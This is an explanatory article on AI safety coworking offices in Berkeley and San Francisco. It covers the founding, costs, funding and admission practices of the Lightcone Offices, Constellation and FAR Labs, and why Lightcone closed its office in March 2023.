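# AI safety coworking hubs in Berkeley: the Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR Labs

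## What the Berkeley offices are and what they were meant to solve

An AI safety hub is a shared office, run by one operator, where several organisations and individuals work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Members have ongoing access, guests come at a member's invitation, and fellows stay for a fixed term. Many members belong to an anchor organisation, one that uses the hub as its main office and supplies much of the hub's membership. Since 2021, four spaces of roughly this kind have opened in Berkeley, California, and a fifth has opened in San Francisco.

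| Space | Operator | Opened | Closed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Lightcone Infrastructure | August 2021 | 24 March 2023 | Desks for researchers, community builders and small organisations |
| Constellation | Redwood Research, later the Constellation Institute | By July 2022 | – | Offices for established organisations; fellowships and events |
| FAR Labs | FAR.AI | March 2023 | – | Desks for organisations and independent researchers |
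| Lighthaven | Lightcone Infrastructure | 2023 | – | Venue for conferences and training programmes |
| Mox (San Francisco) | Manifund | February 2025 | – | Desks and events |

Redwood Research and FAR.AI are research nonprofits. Lightcone Infrastructure also runs the web forum LessWrong, and Manifund is a platform for funding charitable projects. Most of the dates come from the operators. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a set of internal staff messages that Lightcone Infrastructure later made public, covers the first office. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* and a fundraising post by Austin of Manifund cover FAR Labs and Mox.

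Two of the dates are less certain. Constellation was already running in July 2022, when ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism group, described it in a guide for newcomers, but it may well have opened earlier. The year for Lighthaven comes from the Longterm Wiki. Lighthaven is also a hub only in a loose sense. Its operator rents the campus out for events, and Lightcone's staff put the number of permanent residents at 10 to 20, compared with 100 or more people who had nearly permanent access to the old offices.

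### The communities and their funders

For the people in these offices, AI safety has mainly meant preventing catastrophes from very capable systems. Much of this work is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Others in the offices work on policy, security or forecasting. Two older communities supplied many of the field's early members and are important to understanding the offices' history.

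Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. This view gives them a strong reason to care about events that could end the human future, and most longtermists consider advanced AI one of the likeliest causes. ES and Vaidehi called the Berkeley community "overwhelmingly longtermist" and warned visitors interested in other causes, such as global poverty or animal welfare, that they might struggle to find long conversations about them.

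The rationality community grew up around the website LessWrong, and its members care about clear reasoning and took an early interest in AI risk. Two of its organisations are in Berkeley: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. ES and Vaidehi thought rationalists and effective altruists overlapped much more in Berkeley than in any other EA community. Outsiders may know the rationalists from The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), which describes their gatherings with technology figures at Lighthaven, a former hotel. In 2017, Oliver Habryka started the team that revived LessWrong. He later decided that a good website was no longer enough, and in October 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, which he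 runs. By then it had also opened an office, according to its announcement.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds much of AI safety, including the offices. In June 2023 it recommended $3 million for Constellation, which people from roughly 20 organisations were then using, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Two further grants for Constellation's programmes and running costs came to $16.75 million, and Good Ventures lists $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs. Some staff of Open Philanthropy, the main funder, worked from Constellation.

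The FTX Future Fund was a second large grantmaker for longtermist projects. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed it until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, which ended the fund. Its staff also had desks at Constellation in the summer before the collapse. ES and Vaidehi told newcomers to expect complicated social dynamics in a place with so many funders. This seems understated, since people there might eat lunch with someone who decides on their next grant.

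### Why Berkeley

In their guide, ES and Vaidehi attribute the concentration to "founders' effects", meaning that important organisations had started in the Bay Area and others had gathered around them. Readers pointed out in the comments that, of the organisations the guide named, only CFAR had started there. The charity evaluator GiveWell began in New York, MIRI began somewhere else (one reader thought Georgia), and LessWrong began as a remote collaboration. GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be nearer their donors, so "funders' effects" might be a better name, and the guide now gives both.

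The university and nearby companies also matter. The University of California, Berkeley, has the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic alignment group. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Stanford are within driving distance. One commenter on the guide argued that even someone starting from scratch would have had good reason to put safety organisations in the Bay Area, because more AI development probably happens there than in any other metropolitan area.

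Once a few organisations had settled in the Bay Area, it was easier to start an office near them than anywhere else. In October 2021, a reader argued to Lightcone against this concentration, writing that every Bay Area organisation was competing for the same people while New York, Austin, Seattle and London were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. In reply, Lightcone's side conceded most of this. The team hoped for a hub of about 500 people in the Bay within five to ten years and smaller ones in other cities, but it saw a chicken-and-egg problem in starting elsewhere, because an office needs organisations to fill it and the Bay already had them. That problem has not stopped a hub from growing in London, where the London Initiative for Safe AI has outgrown its current premises and agreed to take 82,000 square feet at King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit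 Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026).

None of this explains why the hubs were in Berkeley rather than San Francisco, where so much AI work happens. Before he started Mox, Austin asked people at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy why San Francisco had no hub. Nobody had a good answer, and several said they hoped someone else would build one. Inertia seems the most likely explanation. MIRI, CFAR and the university group were in Berkeley, and each later arrival had a reason to be near those already there.

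### Knowledge that nobody had published

Redwood Research wrote in a hiring notice that it had created Constellation "to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations". That aim implies that knowledge was not spreading well enough by other means. A newcomer to most sciences can learn a lot by reading papers, but in alignment, around 2021 and 2022, many results, drafts, judgements and plans were unpublished and circulated only in conversation and private documents. A person without contacts could not easily learn what others had already tried, who was hiring, or which ideas the people at the centre of the field thought were not worth pursuing.

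In October 2022, for example, Habryka wrote a long list of his views on the field. He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, probably made the world less safe in most scenarios. He reasoned that it lets unaligned systems look aligned while they are still fairly weak, so people take the problem less seriously. He expected that none of the current plans for using AI to do alignment research would work. He also suspected that a substantial share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look respectable. He hedged several of these views. He posted the list on the office's internal Slack in January 2023, and it later appeared in the public post about the offices' closure. Anyone choosing a research topic that autumn would have wanted to know that the head of a major alignment office held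 these views, and why, even if they disagreed with all of them.

Some of the silence is because writing takes time and failed experiments make poor papers. Reputation is another cause. Habryka reported in the same list that influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation, including over posts about whether OpenAI took alignment seriously.

Suppose, then, that a control engineer at a university far from California decides in late 2022 to work on alignment. She knows nobody in the field, so she reads the published papers. RLHF has clear experimental results and a method she can reproduce, and she plans two years of work on getting the same performance from fewer human ratings. Her reading of the papers is correct. She just has no way of knowing that people in Berkeley are arguing over whether progress on this method helps at all, or that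 someone there may have tried her idea in the spring and dropped it. If she had a desk in one of the offices, she could expect some of the following:

- a five-minute conversation with the person who tried it, in place of several months repeating the failure;
- Habryka's objection, and also the answers of people who train models this way and think he is wrong;
- comments on a plan or draft while she can still change it;
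- news of vacancies and grants, and somebody who has seen her work and can vouch for her;
- the vocabulary, which ES and Vaidehi say regulars use without noticing that visitors cannot follow.

Constellation advertises much the same things. A listing for its three-to-six-month *Visiting Fellow* programme offers talks by senior researchers, feedback on research, social events and a workspace open at all hours. In a notice that USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) passed on to doctoral students, Constellation recommended a visit as "a great way to get context" on technical safety and governance.

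The engineer would also absorb opinions, some of them wrong. An idea that everyone at lunch dismisses may only be unpopular. Austin listed groupthink as one reason a coworking space might do harm. Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers had told him they thought better after getting away from Berkeley or the core of the community, though he did not know whether their work confirmed this.

Spreading knowledge was not the operators' only purpose. FAR.AI described FAR Labs as "an investment in operations and coordination", and it spent the first six months on the office, the food and the equipment. A small research group that does not have to negotiate a lease or order lunch has more time for research, even if its members never speak to the group next door.

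### Two hypotheses

The knowledge-spreading hypothesis is that hubs bring unpublished knowledge to people who would otherwise not get it. Constellation makes this case for itself. It writes on a jobs site that its continuous operation helps it orient and connect people who are newer to the field. Its own website says that "some papers only exist because their authors met at Constellation" and quotes Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who credits conversations there with forming his views on which threats and research directions matter. The engineer in the example needs this kind of learning. But Constellation chose to quote Marks, and two authors who met there may both have been well connected before they arrived.

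The insider hypothesis is that hubs mainly strengthen ties among people who already know each other. The best-placed people to report this pattern ran an office themselves. Habryka wrote in 2022 that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, along with more money and status, had made "inner circle dynamics" a lot worse. A colleague who helped run the Lightcone Offices saw few new collaborations there except between people with a long shared history. Both men were explaining their disillusionment when they published this, and neither gave a count.

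Better evidence would show who worked with whom and when they first met. Joint projects between former strangers would support the knowledge-spreading hypothesis, and so would newcomers changing their plans because of something they learned at the offices and could not have read. The insider hypothesis would look stronger if most joint work came from old colleagues and most desks went to people whose employer or friends were already there.

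Head counts and later careers are much weaker evidence of whether the offices help. Constellation reports more than 200 people a week, and dozens of past participants who went on to safety jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood. But a programme that picks promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, which is known as a selection effect. Researchers could account for this by comparing people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, or by using chance differences in who sat near whom, as economists have done in coworking spaces for startups.

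Both hypotheses can be true of the same office. It might teach a great deal to the few newcomers it admits each year but leave everyone without a desk further behind, because more of the field's conversation happens inside. Tighter ties among insiders can also be useful, for instance when two organisations discover over lunch that they are running the same experiment. Neither Redwood's nor Habryka's stated purpose mentions the engineer. Redwood's was sharing between existing organisations, and Habryka wrote that he had built the Lightcone Offices to strengthen an ecosystem he then believed in.

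## How the Lightcone Offices were founded, paid for and run

The team that opened the Lightcone Offices had spent most of the previous four years running the website LessWrong. By 2021 the LessWrong team had taken on so many other projects that its name no longer fitted. It was building grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he gives much of his money. By the team's count, it had helped them distribute over $30 million. It also ran meetups, worked on two other web forums, and had just held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people. The team announced its new name, Lightcone Infrastructure, on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). The new office was one of the reasons for the change. In the announcement, Habryka recalled that he decided to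 drop the old name after his colleagues laughed at him for saying in a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team should set as a top priority for LessWrong.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, Habryka traces the LessWrong web team's idea of opening an office to interviews with the site's users. More and more of them said that their work suffered because they could not find collaborators or get good, detailed feedback, and new website features could do little about either problem. They had also just spent a year in lockdown, and the team saw the end of the pandemic as a chance to build better places to meet than had existed before it.

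Habryka wrote that account three years later, while asking for money to run a building, so it may be tidier than the thinking was at the time. But his comments from October 2021 are similar. He wanted a campus where people could talk properly in person, which he hoped would make them better at research, at reacting to fast-moving crises, and at high-stakes negotiations. The team advertised for a generalist to help build the in-person community and invited anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people to get in touch.

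### A prototype in a WeWork

The first version was much smaller. Lightcone rented space in downtown Berkeley from WeWork, which rents out furnished and serviced offices on short terms. Lightcone Infrastructure later explained that it had the office running in three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed it for 12 to 24 months. The team did not yet know whether people wanted an office.

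Lightcone rented a second floor for part of 2022. It provided desks, food and drink, and an internal Slack. Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka and two other colleagues, described the job as offering a basic resource and then getting out of people's way. Lightcone also kept two houses, called Lighthouses, where visitors to the office could book a room for up to three weeks.

By January 2023, the office had three anchor organisations: FAR (the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR.AI); AI Impacts, which researches how AI may develop and affect society; and Encultured, a start-up. That month, Pace interviewed their leaders and 13 individual contributors to find out how a closure would affect them.

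Many participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, worked at the office for two and a half months. Some of the teams working on shard theory, an attempt to explain how training gives an AI system its values, also worked there, though it is unclear for how long. A few members organised activities for the others. Alex Mennen gave maths talks, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, ran exercises in applying a single concept to new situations.

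### How many people used it

Lightcone published three figures for the size of the office, and they measure different things.

The best attendance figures come from the door system. Lightcone charted how many different people used a keycard in each week of 2022, excluding the first three. Members often brought guests, who had no keycards, so Lightcone thought the total number of people who came was 30 to 50% higher.

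Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office over its lifetime. It added 200 to 300 people to the number in the keycard data to account for guests, parties and the months outside the chart. This implies that about 300 different people used a keycard in 2022.

The figure of 100 or more people with near-permanent access dates only from early 2025. If it is roughly right, these members made up only about a third of keycard holders and fewer than one in five of all users. The other keycard holders were presumably MATS participants and people on shorter stays. The smaller figure is better for judging what the office cost per person, because the 500 to 600 users include people who came to a single party as well as people who worked there every day for a year.

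### What it cost

When Lightcone announced the closure, it gave four running costs. Three were monthly figures, and the fourth was a guess at the yearly cost of its core staff's time.

| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Core staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 |

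The staff figure is plausible. In a later breakdown of its spending, Lightcone counted half of one core staff member and one contractor towards the offices and the Lighthouses, and half of its $150,000 starting salary is $75,000.

Some readers gave a much higher total. One commenter put the cost at about $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, which is the total of the four numbers if the yearly staff cost is read as monthly. Another listed the same $185,000 as the total of a table whose rows add up to $116,250.

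Divided among 100 members, $116,250 a month is about $1,160 each, or $14,000 a year, a little over 9% of Lightcone's starting salary. If a member's work was worth about as much as that salary, the office had to make the member roughly a tenth more productive to pay for itself. That doesn't seem difficult for someone who would otherwise have worked alone at home. For an employee of FAR or AI Impacts, part of the money replaced rent that the employer would otherwise have paid.

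One critic guessed that 30 people worked at the office full time and would have been a third less productive without it, so the office added the work of about ten people. He argued that $185,000 a month could instead cover salaries, lodging and office space for 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be working on AI risk. His monthly figure was too high. At the correct cost, his rates would pay for about 31 people, which is still three times as many as the office added. But the result depends heavily on his guess of 30. If all 100 members had worked there full time and gained as much as he supposed, the office would have added the work of about 33 people, slightly more than the 31 in Europe.

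Lightcone's side disputed the European half of the comparison. It replied that people who are given money will take it and nominally try to please the donor, but that getting them to do specific, hard things is much more difficult. It thought free offices like this were worthwhile only where teams were already working on good projects. This answer is reasonable, but it also means that Lightcone saw the office more as a way to help people already in the field than as a way to bring in new ones.

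### The $3 million figure

A reader commenting on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, estimated that the office cost about $2.1 million over 18 months. Lightcone replied that the total was closer to $3 million, mainly because it had rented two floors for five or six months. Rent in those months was closer to $140,000, and food and drink also cost more.

The two totals can be reconciled, at least roughly:

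- From August 2021 to March 2023 is 20 months, counting both ends. At $116,250 a month, that comes to $2.33 million.
- Six months of a second floor at $70,000 add $420,000.
- If spending on food and drink doubled in those months, which is an assumption, it adds another $210,000.

The total is about $2.96 million. Lightcone estimated that it had also spent $136,000 on furniture, about half of which it expected to reuse. Including furniture would bring the total to slightly over $3 million.

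Elsewhere Lightcone put the rent for both floors at about $1.2 million a year, which is $100,000 a month rather than $140,000. At that rent, the total before furniture would be closer to $2.7 million. The $3 million covers the whole time the office was open, but another commenter subtracted it from Lightcone's income for 2022 alone and so overstated the office's cost that year. In its later breakdown, Lightcone put the combined cost of the offices and the Lighthouses at $2.25 million for one year.

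### Why the rent was so high

Lightcone estimated that it paid about 1.5 times as much rent as it needed to. For one floor, that means it could have paid around $47,000 a month, $23,000 less than it did. It paid the extra for flexibility. At first the team wanted to start quickly and test the idea. It then spent about a year working out where to move for the long term, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months during that time.

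The premium may have been larger than Lightcone thought. Someone who had looked for offices in Berkeley in early 2023 reported asking prices of $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot a month. Lightcone's two floors totaled 14,000 square feet, so even at the lower rent of $1.2 million a year it was paying just over $7. But WeWork's price includes utilities and servicing, which an ordinary lease does not, so the true difference is smaller.

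The extra $23,000 a month adds up to $460,000 over 20 months. Lightcone did get some benefit from paying it. Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a nearby hotel it had bought, and when it dropped that plan in January 2023, it was able to close the office within two months.

### Who paid

Members did not pay for their desks. Donors covered the cost through grants that supported all of Lightcone's work, including the website, so it is impossible to tell what share of the office each donor paid for. The grants formally went to CFAR because Lightcone had no legal entity of its own.

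The traceable funding in 2021 came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,055,000 from Tallinn for LessWrong in the half-year before the office opened. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a further $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation for the second half of the year, with Lightcone now named as the recipient. Five months of the office at the normal rate cost about $580,000, so these grants could have comfortably covered its first months.

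Much more money arrived in 2022. Lightcone listed that year's income when a reader asked where it got its funds. Leaving out a construction loan of $3.3 million from Tallinn, which was for the hotel, it received $9.5 million:

| Funder | Received in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million | 47% |
| FTX Future Fund | $4.0 million | 42% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.0 million | 11% |

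These shares slightly overstate Open Philanthropy's importance in that year. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, which mentions the offices by name, describes its $4.5 million as two grants over two years. If only half of it belongs to 2022, the FTX Future Fund supplied 55% of the year's money. The last FTX payment, $1.5 million, is listed for November, the month the exchange collapsed. Lightcone later thought there were good arguments that it owed about that much to FTX's creditors, and worried that they might ask for the full $4 million.

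*Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (Habryka, 2023) ranks the funders differently, with Open Philanthropy first and Tallinn second. Tallinn's grants in 2021 and 2022 total about $2.4 million, well below what FTX gave. Habryka may have counted earlier years or Tallinn's loans, or left out FTX, which no longer existed.

Money was unusually easy to get in this period. One of Lightcone's staff wrote afterwards that two funders with billions of dollars had been looking for projects to reduce catastrophic risks and could not find enough, so he didn't feel that the office was taking money from anyone else. The critic with the European plan disagreed, saying that a lack of funds was severely limiting useful work on AI risk. Both could be right if the big funders had plenty of money but gave it mostly to people they already knew.

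SFF's records offer some support for this. A small panel of recommenders estimates how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. The donors then state how far they want to defer to each recommender, and software combines the answers. Habryka was a recommender in both 2021 rounds, which funded LessWrong and then Lightcone. Katja Grace of AI Impacts was a recommender in the first round, when AI Impacts received $303,000. The donors made the final decisions, and SFF did not explain in either announcement how it treated recommenders' own organisations.

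Lightcone and its tenants also shared donors. In late 2022 Tallinn gave $1 million to Lightcone, $546,000 to AI Impacts and $524,000 to FAR, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). He was helping to pay for both the researchers and their offices. This is unsurprising for a donor, since an organisation without free desks would have had to ask him for rent money. But it shows how few people a group needed to win over to be well placed in Berkeley.

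### Who got in

Lightcone invited people to the office, and Pace made many of the decisions. In January 2023 he told members how he and his colleagues had mostly drawn the line:

- **Respected work.** They invited people whose work on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, they respected or were actively excited about.
- **Good standing.** They invited people and organisations with a good position in the EA and longtermist world, together with their staff and affiliates. Pace's examples of good standing were widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and having founded organisations that had got a lot done.
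- **Grounds for exclusion.** They kept out people who they thought would put many others off working there, for instance because they lacked basic social skills or frightened people. They also kept out those who they thought had broken important norms, with lying and sexual assault as the examples.

The exclusions put serious misconduct in the same category as awkwardness, and Habryka came to regret how he had treated awkward people.

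Pace wrote that good standing had dominated many of his choices over the previous 12 months. He did not say how this had happened, but a plausible reason is that standing is easier to check than the quality of someone's work. To judge the work, Lightcone's staff had to read it and form an opinion, and even experts disagree about what good alignment work is, whereas anyone can check in a minute whether a person has a grant from Open Philanthropy. An organisation in good standing also brought in its employees and affiliates, so a single decision could admit several people whose work nobody at Lightcone had looked at.

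In effect, Lightcone had handed its funders part of the decision about whom to admit. Open Philanthropy and FTX paid for much of the office, and a large grant from either was a reason to let someone in. Someone the funders had turned down could still get a desk if Lightcone's staff noticed and liked their work. Pace was unhappy with the result. He wrote that the office increasingly admitted people because of their good standing who, as far as he knew, had done no great work and who he did not believe were there because they cared about ethics.

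The test could reveal little about a person's character, as an exchange after the closure shows. A commenter doubted that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, could have gained good standing at the offices without his money. One of Lightcone's staff answered that he had earned it, because he had spent years in the EA community, his ethical views were sophisticated and respected people had agreed to work with him. Had the offices existed five years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was starting his first trading firm, Lightcone would probably have invited him in if he had asked.

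People could also get in as a member's guest, which was common but required knowing a member, or as a MATS participant, which was probably the best route for a newcomer. Pace was not satisfied with the MATS route. He would have preferred to spend four days with the candidates at a workshop and then invest in a smaller number of the best.

The control engineer from the earlier example would have struggled to get into the office. She had no grant, no employer in good standing and no member to bring her as a guest. She could have published something good and hoped that one of a handful of people at Lightcone read it. Otherwise, her best chance was to apply to MATS and, if accepted, spend about ten weeks at the office.

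## Why Lightcone closed its offices in March 2023

On 26 January 2023, Ben Pace announced on the office Slack that the Lightcone Offices would close in two months. Lightcone closed them because Habryka had come to think they might be making the world worse. Pace agreed with the decision, partly for his own reasons. One of Lightcone's staff later wrote that cost had little to do with it and that Open Philanthropy would probably have kept paying.

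### From the first doubts to the last day

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Habryka writes his list of doubts about the community and his own work |
| 8 November 2022 | Lightcone signs the agreement to buy the Rose Garden Inn, as FTX is collapsing |
| January 2023 | Pace interviews 16 people who use the office |
| 26 January 2023 | Pace announces the closure to members |
| Early February 2023 | Habryka discusses the decision in a podcast interview |
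| Mid-February 2023 | Pace posts the announcement in a discussion thread on LessWrong |
| Mid-March 2023 | Lightcone publishes the internal messages about its reasons |
| 24 March 2023 | The office closes, with a goodbye party |

The original plan was to move the office to the Inn and keep it much the same, but with more bedrooms for visitors and a space for events. Habryka described this plan in *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023), an interview with Daniel Filan, who had free use of the offices. Habryka recalled that the purchase agreement came on the same day that Sam Bankman-Fried was assuring people on Twitter that FTX had the money.

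It is hard to say exactly when the team changed its mind. A colleague of Habryka's wrote that for about the last six months the office was open, they had expected to do something quite different afterwards, which would put the first change in September 2022. Habryka's October list fits that date, but the team kept its plan to move the office to the Inn until January.

Members had eight weeks' notice. Pace thought this was long enough not to disrupt any MATS mentorships. He invited everyone to discuss the closure over lunch the next day, and offered to put anyone who wanted to keep their room in touch with WeWork, which charged $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks.

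The reasons became public because a colleague pressed Habryka and Pace to publish them. In another message, the team said they were still working through their thoughts and did not feel ready to write a proper account, so Lightcone Infrastructure published Slack messages instead. These were written for readers who mostly knew the background, and at least one was written very quickly, so it would be unfair to expect a finished argument.

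### Habryka's argument

Pace asked Habryka to state his reasoning briefly for the announcement. His argument had four steps:

1. The office was worth running only if the community around it (EA, AI alignment and the rationality community together) was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems.
2. Habryka had come to doubt that it was.
3. The office helped this community grow and speed up, more or less indiscriminately.
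4. The office might therefore be doing harm, and he could not justify putting so much effort and money into it.

He wrote that he respected many of the people at the office, and that in many possible futures, maybe most, he would return to building things for them. He did not claim that the community was bad on balance. He could think this and still have reason to close the office, because the decision depended on how likely the harm was and how bad it would be.

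As an invented example, suppose the office does 10 units of good if the community is on track and 10 units of harm if it isn't, and that running it costs 1 unit. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, so the office is worth running if *p* is below 45%. If the possible harm is 20 units instead of 10, the limit falls to 30%. Someone who thinks the community is probably on track, but that the possible harm is twice the possible good, could therefore reasonably close the office. Habryka gave no figures and wrote only that the probability of harm was high enough.

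He also considered how easily he could undo the decision. He told Filan that he could set up similar offices again in about three months. Selling the Inn would have cost about $2 million in fees and expected losses, and finding a buyer might have taken one employee a year. The interest on the Inn was also well below what Lightcone paid WeWork for similar capacity. So he closed the rented office and kept the hotel while he thought about what to do with it. Three months may be optimistic, because although Lightcone could have rented new rooms that quickly, its old tenants would by then have signed leases elsewhere.

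### Why he had lost trust in the community

Habryka's reasons for distrust date from late 2022 and early 2023. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world* (Habryka and kave, 2023), a September 2023 dialogue with a friend who posts as kave, he wrote that his thinking had changed a lot since the closing post. He was no more optimistic about the community, though, and still expected it to do a lot of damage.

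Habryka thought FTX was extreme in scale but not very unusual for the community. Elsewhere in it he saw the same lax attitude to honesty and readiness to go ahead with a plan because its expected results seemed to justify it. Filan objected that FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange and not really an EA organisation. Habryka replied that FTX also ran the Future Fund, whose staff spent about half their time at FTX's offices in the Bahamas.

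Much of Habryka's evidence came from an earlier job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations. He told Filan that people there had often deceived each other and that colleagues had reacted with surprising apathy. One example was CEA's merger with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. His best guess was that the leaders had timed it for the week of a large conference, when likely critics would be busy. Habryka added a correction after later talking to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had been CEA's chief executive. MacAskill had scheduled the merger himself and was fairly confident that he had not picked the date for tactical reasons. Habryka stood by most of his other criticisms. His account deserves some weight because he had worked at CEA, but he had to guess at people's motives, and at least one of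 his guesses looks doubtful.

A commenter asked how an office could lead to another FTX. One of Lightcone's staff described how a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics could get a desk because of their good standing in the community, recruit talented people who expect to do good, and then use them for something corrupt. This could happen, but it is a better reason to choose members more carefully than to have none.

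**The AI companies.** Habryka believed that the community and its ideas had contributed substantially to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better about a world without any of them. He was especially worried about Anthropic. As he understood its plan, the company would build advanced systems to gain influence, and its leaders would then behave more carefully than their competitors. This required trusting those leaders, and he thought he could judge their character only marginally better than he had been able to judge the character of FTX's leaders.

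One commenter accepted the claim about Anthropic but wanted more evidence for the other two, since founders talking to each other at EA-related conferences does not show that OpenAI would never have existed without EA. Habryka's view was less extreme than some readers thought. When one asked whether he believed the community had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade, he put the chance at about 3%.

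**Research that sped up AI.** Habryka guessed that work on RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, which he thought had drawn in a great deal of investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. He found much alignment research suspiciously hard to tell apart from ordinary work on making AI more capable, and suspected that researchers liked it that way because they could get credit for both. Warnings about very capable AI also seemed to him to have made people keener to build it. He did consider that worried people might instead have contributed so much to AI progress because the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and who might have done well in AI anyway.

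His claim that many alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look respectable led to a long argument. One commenter put the share at 10 to 20%. Habryka thought this was too low and placed all of DeepMind's alignment work in the category. A researcher there called that "pretty wild" and listed the team's work on interpretability, supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and several other topics. He agreed that a fair part of his own work was meant to persuade people that the problem was real, and thought this was a good use of his time. Another reader suspected that the two sides were counting different people, since the share depends on whether "the field" includes everyone who has an AI safety grant or builds models at Anthropic.

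The strength of these reasons depends a lot on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If alignment is fairly easy, it matters much less that the community sped AI up. One commenter, who had lowered his estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10%, concluded that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they believed.

### The office as an inner circle

Habryka also feared that by founding the offices he had cemented a social hierarchy based on things he didn't much care about, a worry that would apply even to a community that was on track. Even he, one of the best-connected people in Berkeley, had become stressed about being left out of some important function or circle.

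He told Filan he thought this had happened because a bad coworker can do much more damage than a bad commenter on LessWrong, where anyone can open an account. An office therefore has to be choosier and ends up with a narrower range of people. He thought this mattered in Berkeley because social and working life had gathered around Lightcone and Constellation, and people felt they had to be in one or the other. It would not have mattered much in a city with many such places. He wished there had been lots of groups of 10 to 20 people instead, each with strong opinions and its own money.

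Money was the main reason people felt they had to stay close to the community. Almost every project depended on Open Philanthropy or, until it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund, and people reasonably feared missing out if they weren't around when others discussed how to divide the money. If this is right, closing the Lightcone Offices could not have fixed the problem. The community still depended on a few funders, and with one of the two main offices gone, the other may have become even more important.

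Habryka's clearest regret was giving in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, which he now thought was "probably a terrible mistake". He didn't say who had pressed him or how many people he had turned away. Slight awkwardness seems to fall well short of Lightcone's own grounds for exclusion. The mistake was particularly damaging for this office because Habryka had come to it from running a web forum, where people could contribute for years without anyone knowing or caring how they behaved in person.

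A member who had worked there since soon after it opened thought the trouble came from giving desks away. Free desks attract more people than an office can hold, so the staff must constantly say no, and they end up choosing people by status. The member believed this had burnt out the Lightcone team and suggested charging for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. Members could also bring guests if they paid for them. Charging would have spared Lightcone many awkward refusals, and its staff later came to favour it too. It would not necessarily have helped newcomers, because the people who can most easily pay for a desk usually have a salary or a grant already.

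### Pace's reasons

Pace shared many of Habryka's doubts about the community, but he also had complaints about offices in general.

He disliked running two sites. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to notice problems and changes in its culture. The old plan of moving everyone to the Inn would have solved this, so having two sites was a reason to leave WeWork but not to stop running an office.

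Pace also found an office hard to experiment with. He wanted to help people start projects, pick up useful concepts and hold arguments to a higher standard, but an operator can't keep changing what it offers once a hundred people depend on their desks. He would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences, and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

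The members also disappointed Pace, partly because strangers so seldom started projects together. He thought that, with a few exceptions, they had no great ambitions for themselves or each other. One sign he looked for was whether people made songs, stories or in-jokes about the place, and soon after the opening he felt that nobody was going to commit to it that fully. This is a strange test, since many productive laboratories would fail it, and Pace himself pointed out that an office captures only part of people's lives.

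Pace also thought that many newcomers to EA wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues, or had noticed how freely funders were handing out money. He remembered someone who joined the office to collaborate on a project and said they were looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of the best-known thinkers in alignment. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they said they didn't know much about him and were repeating something a colleague often said.

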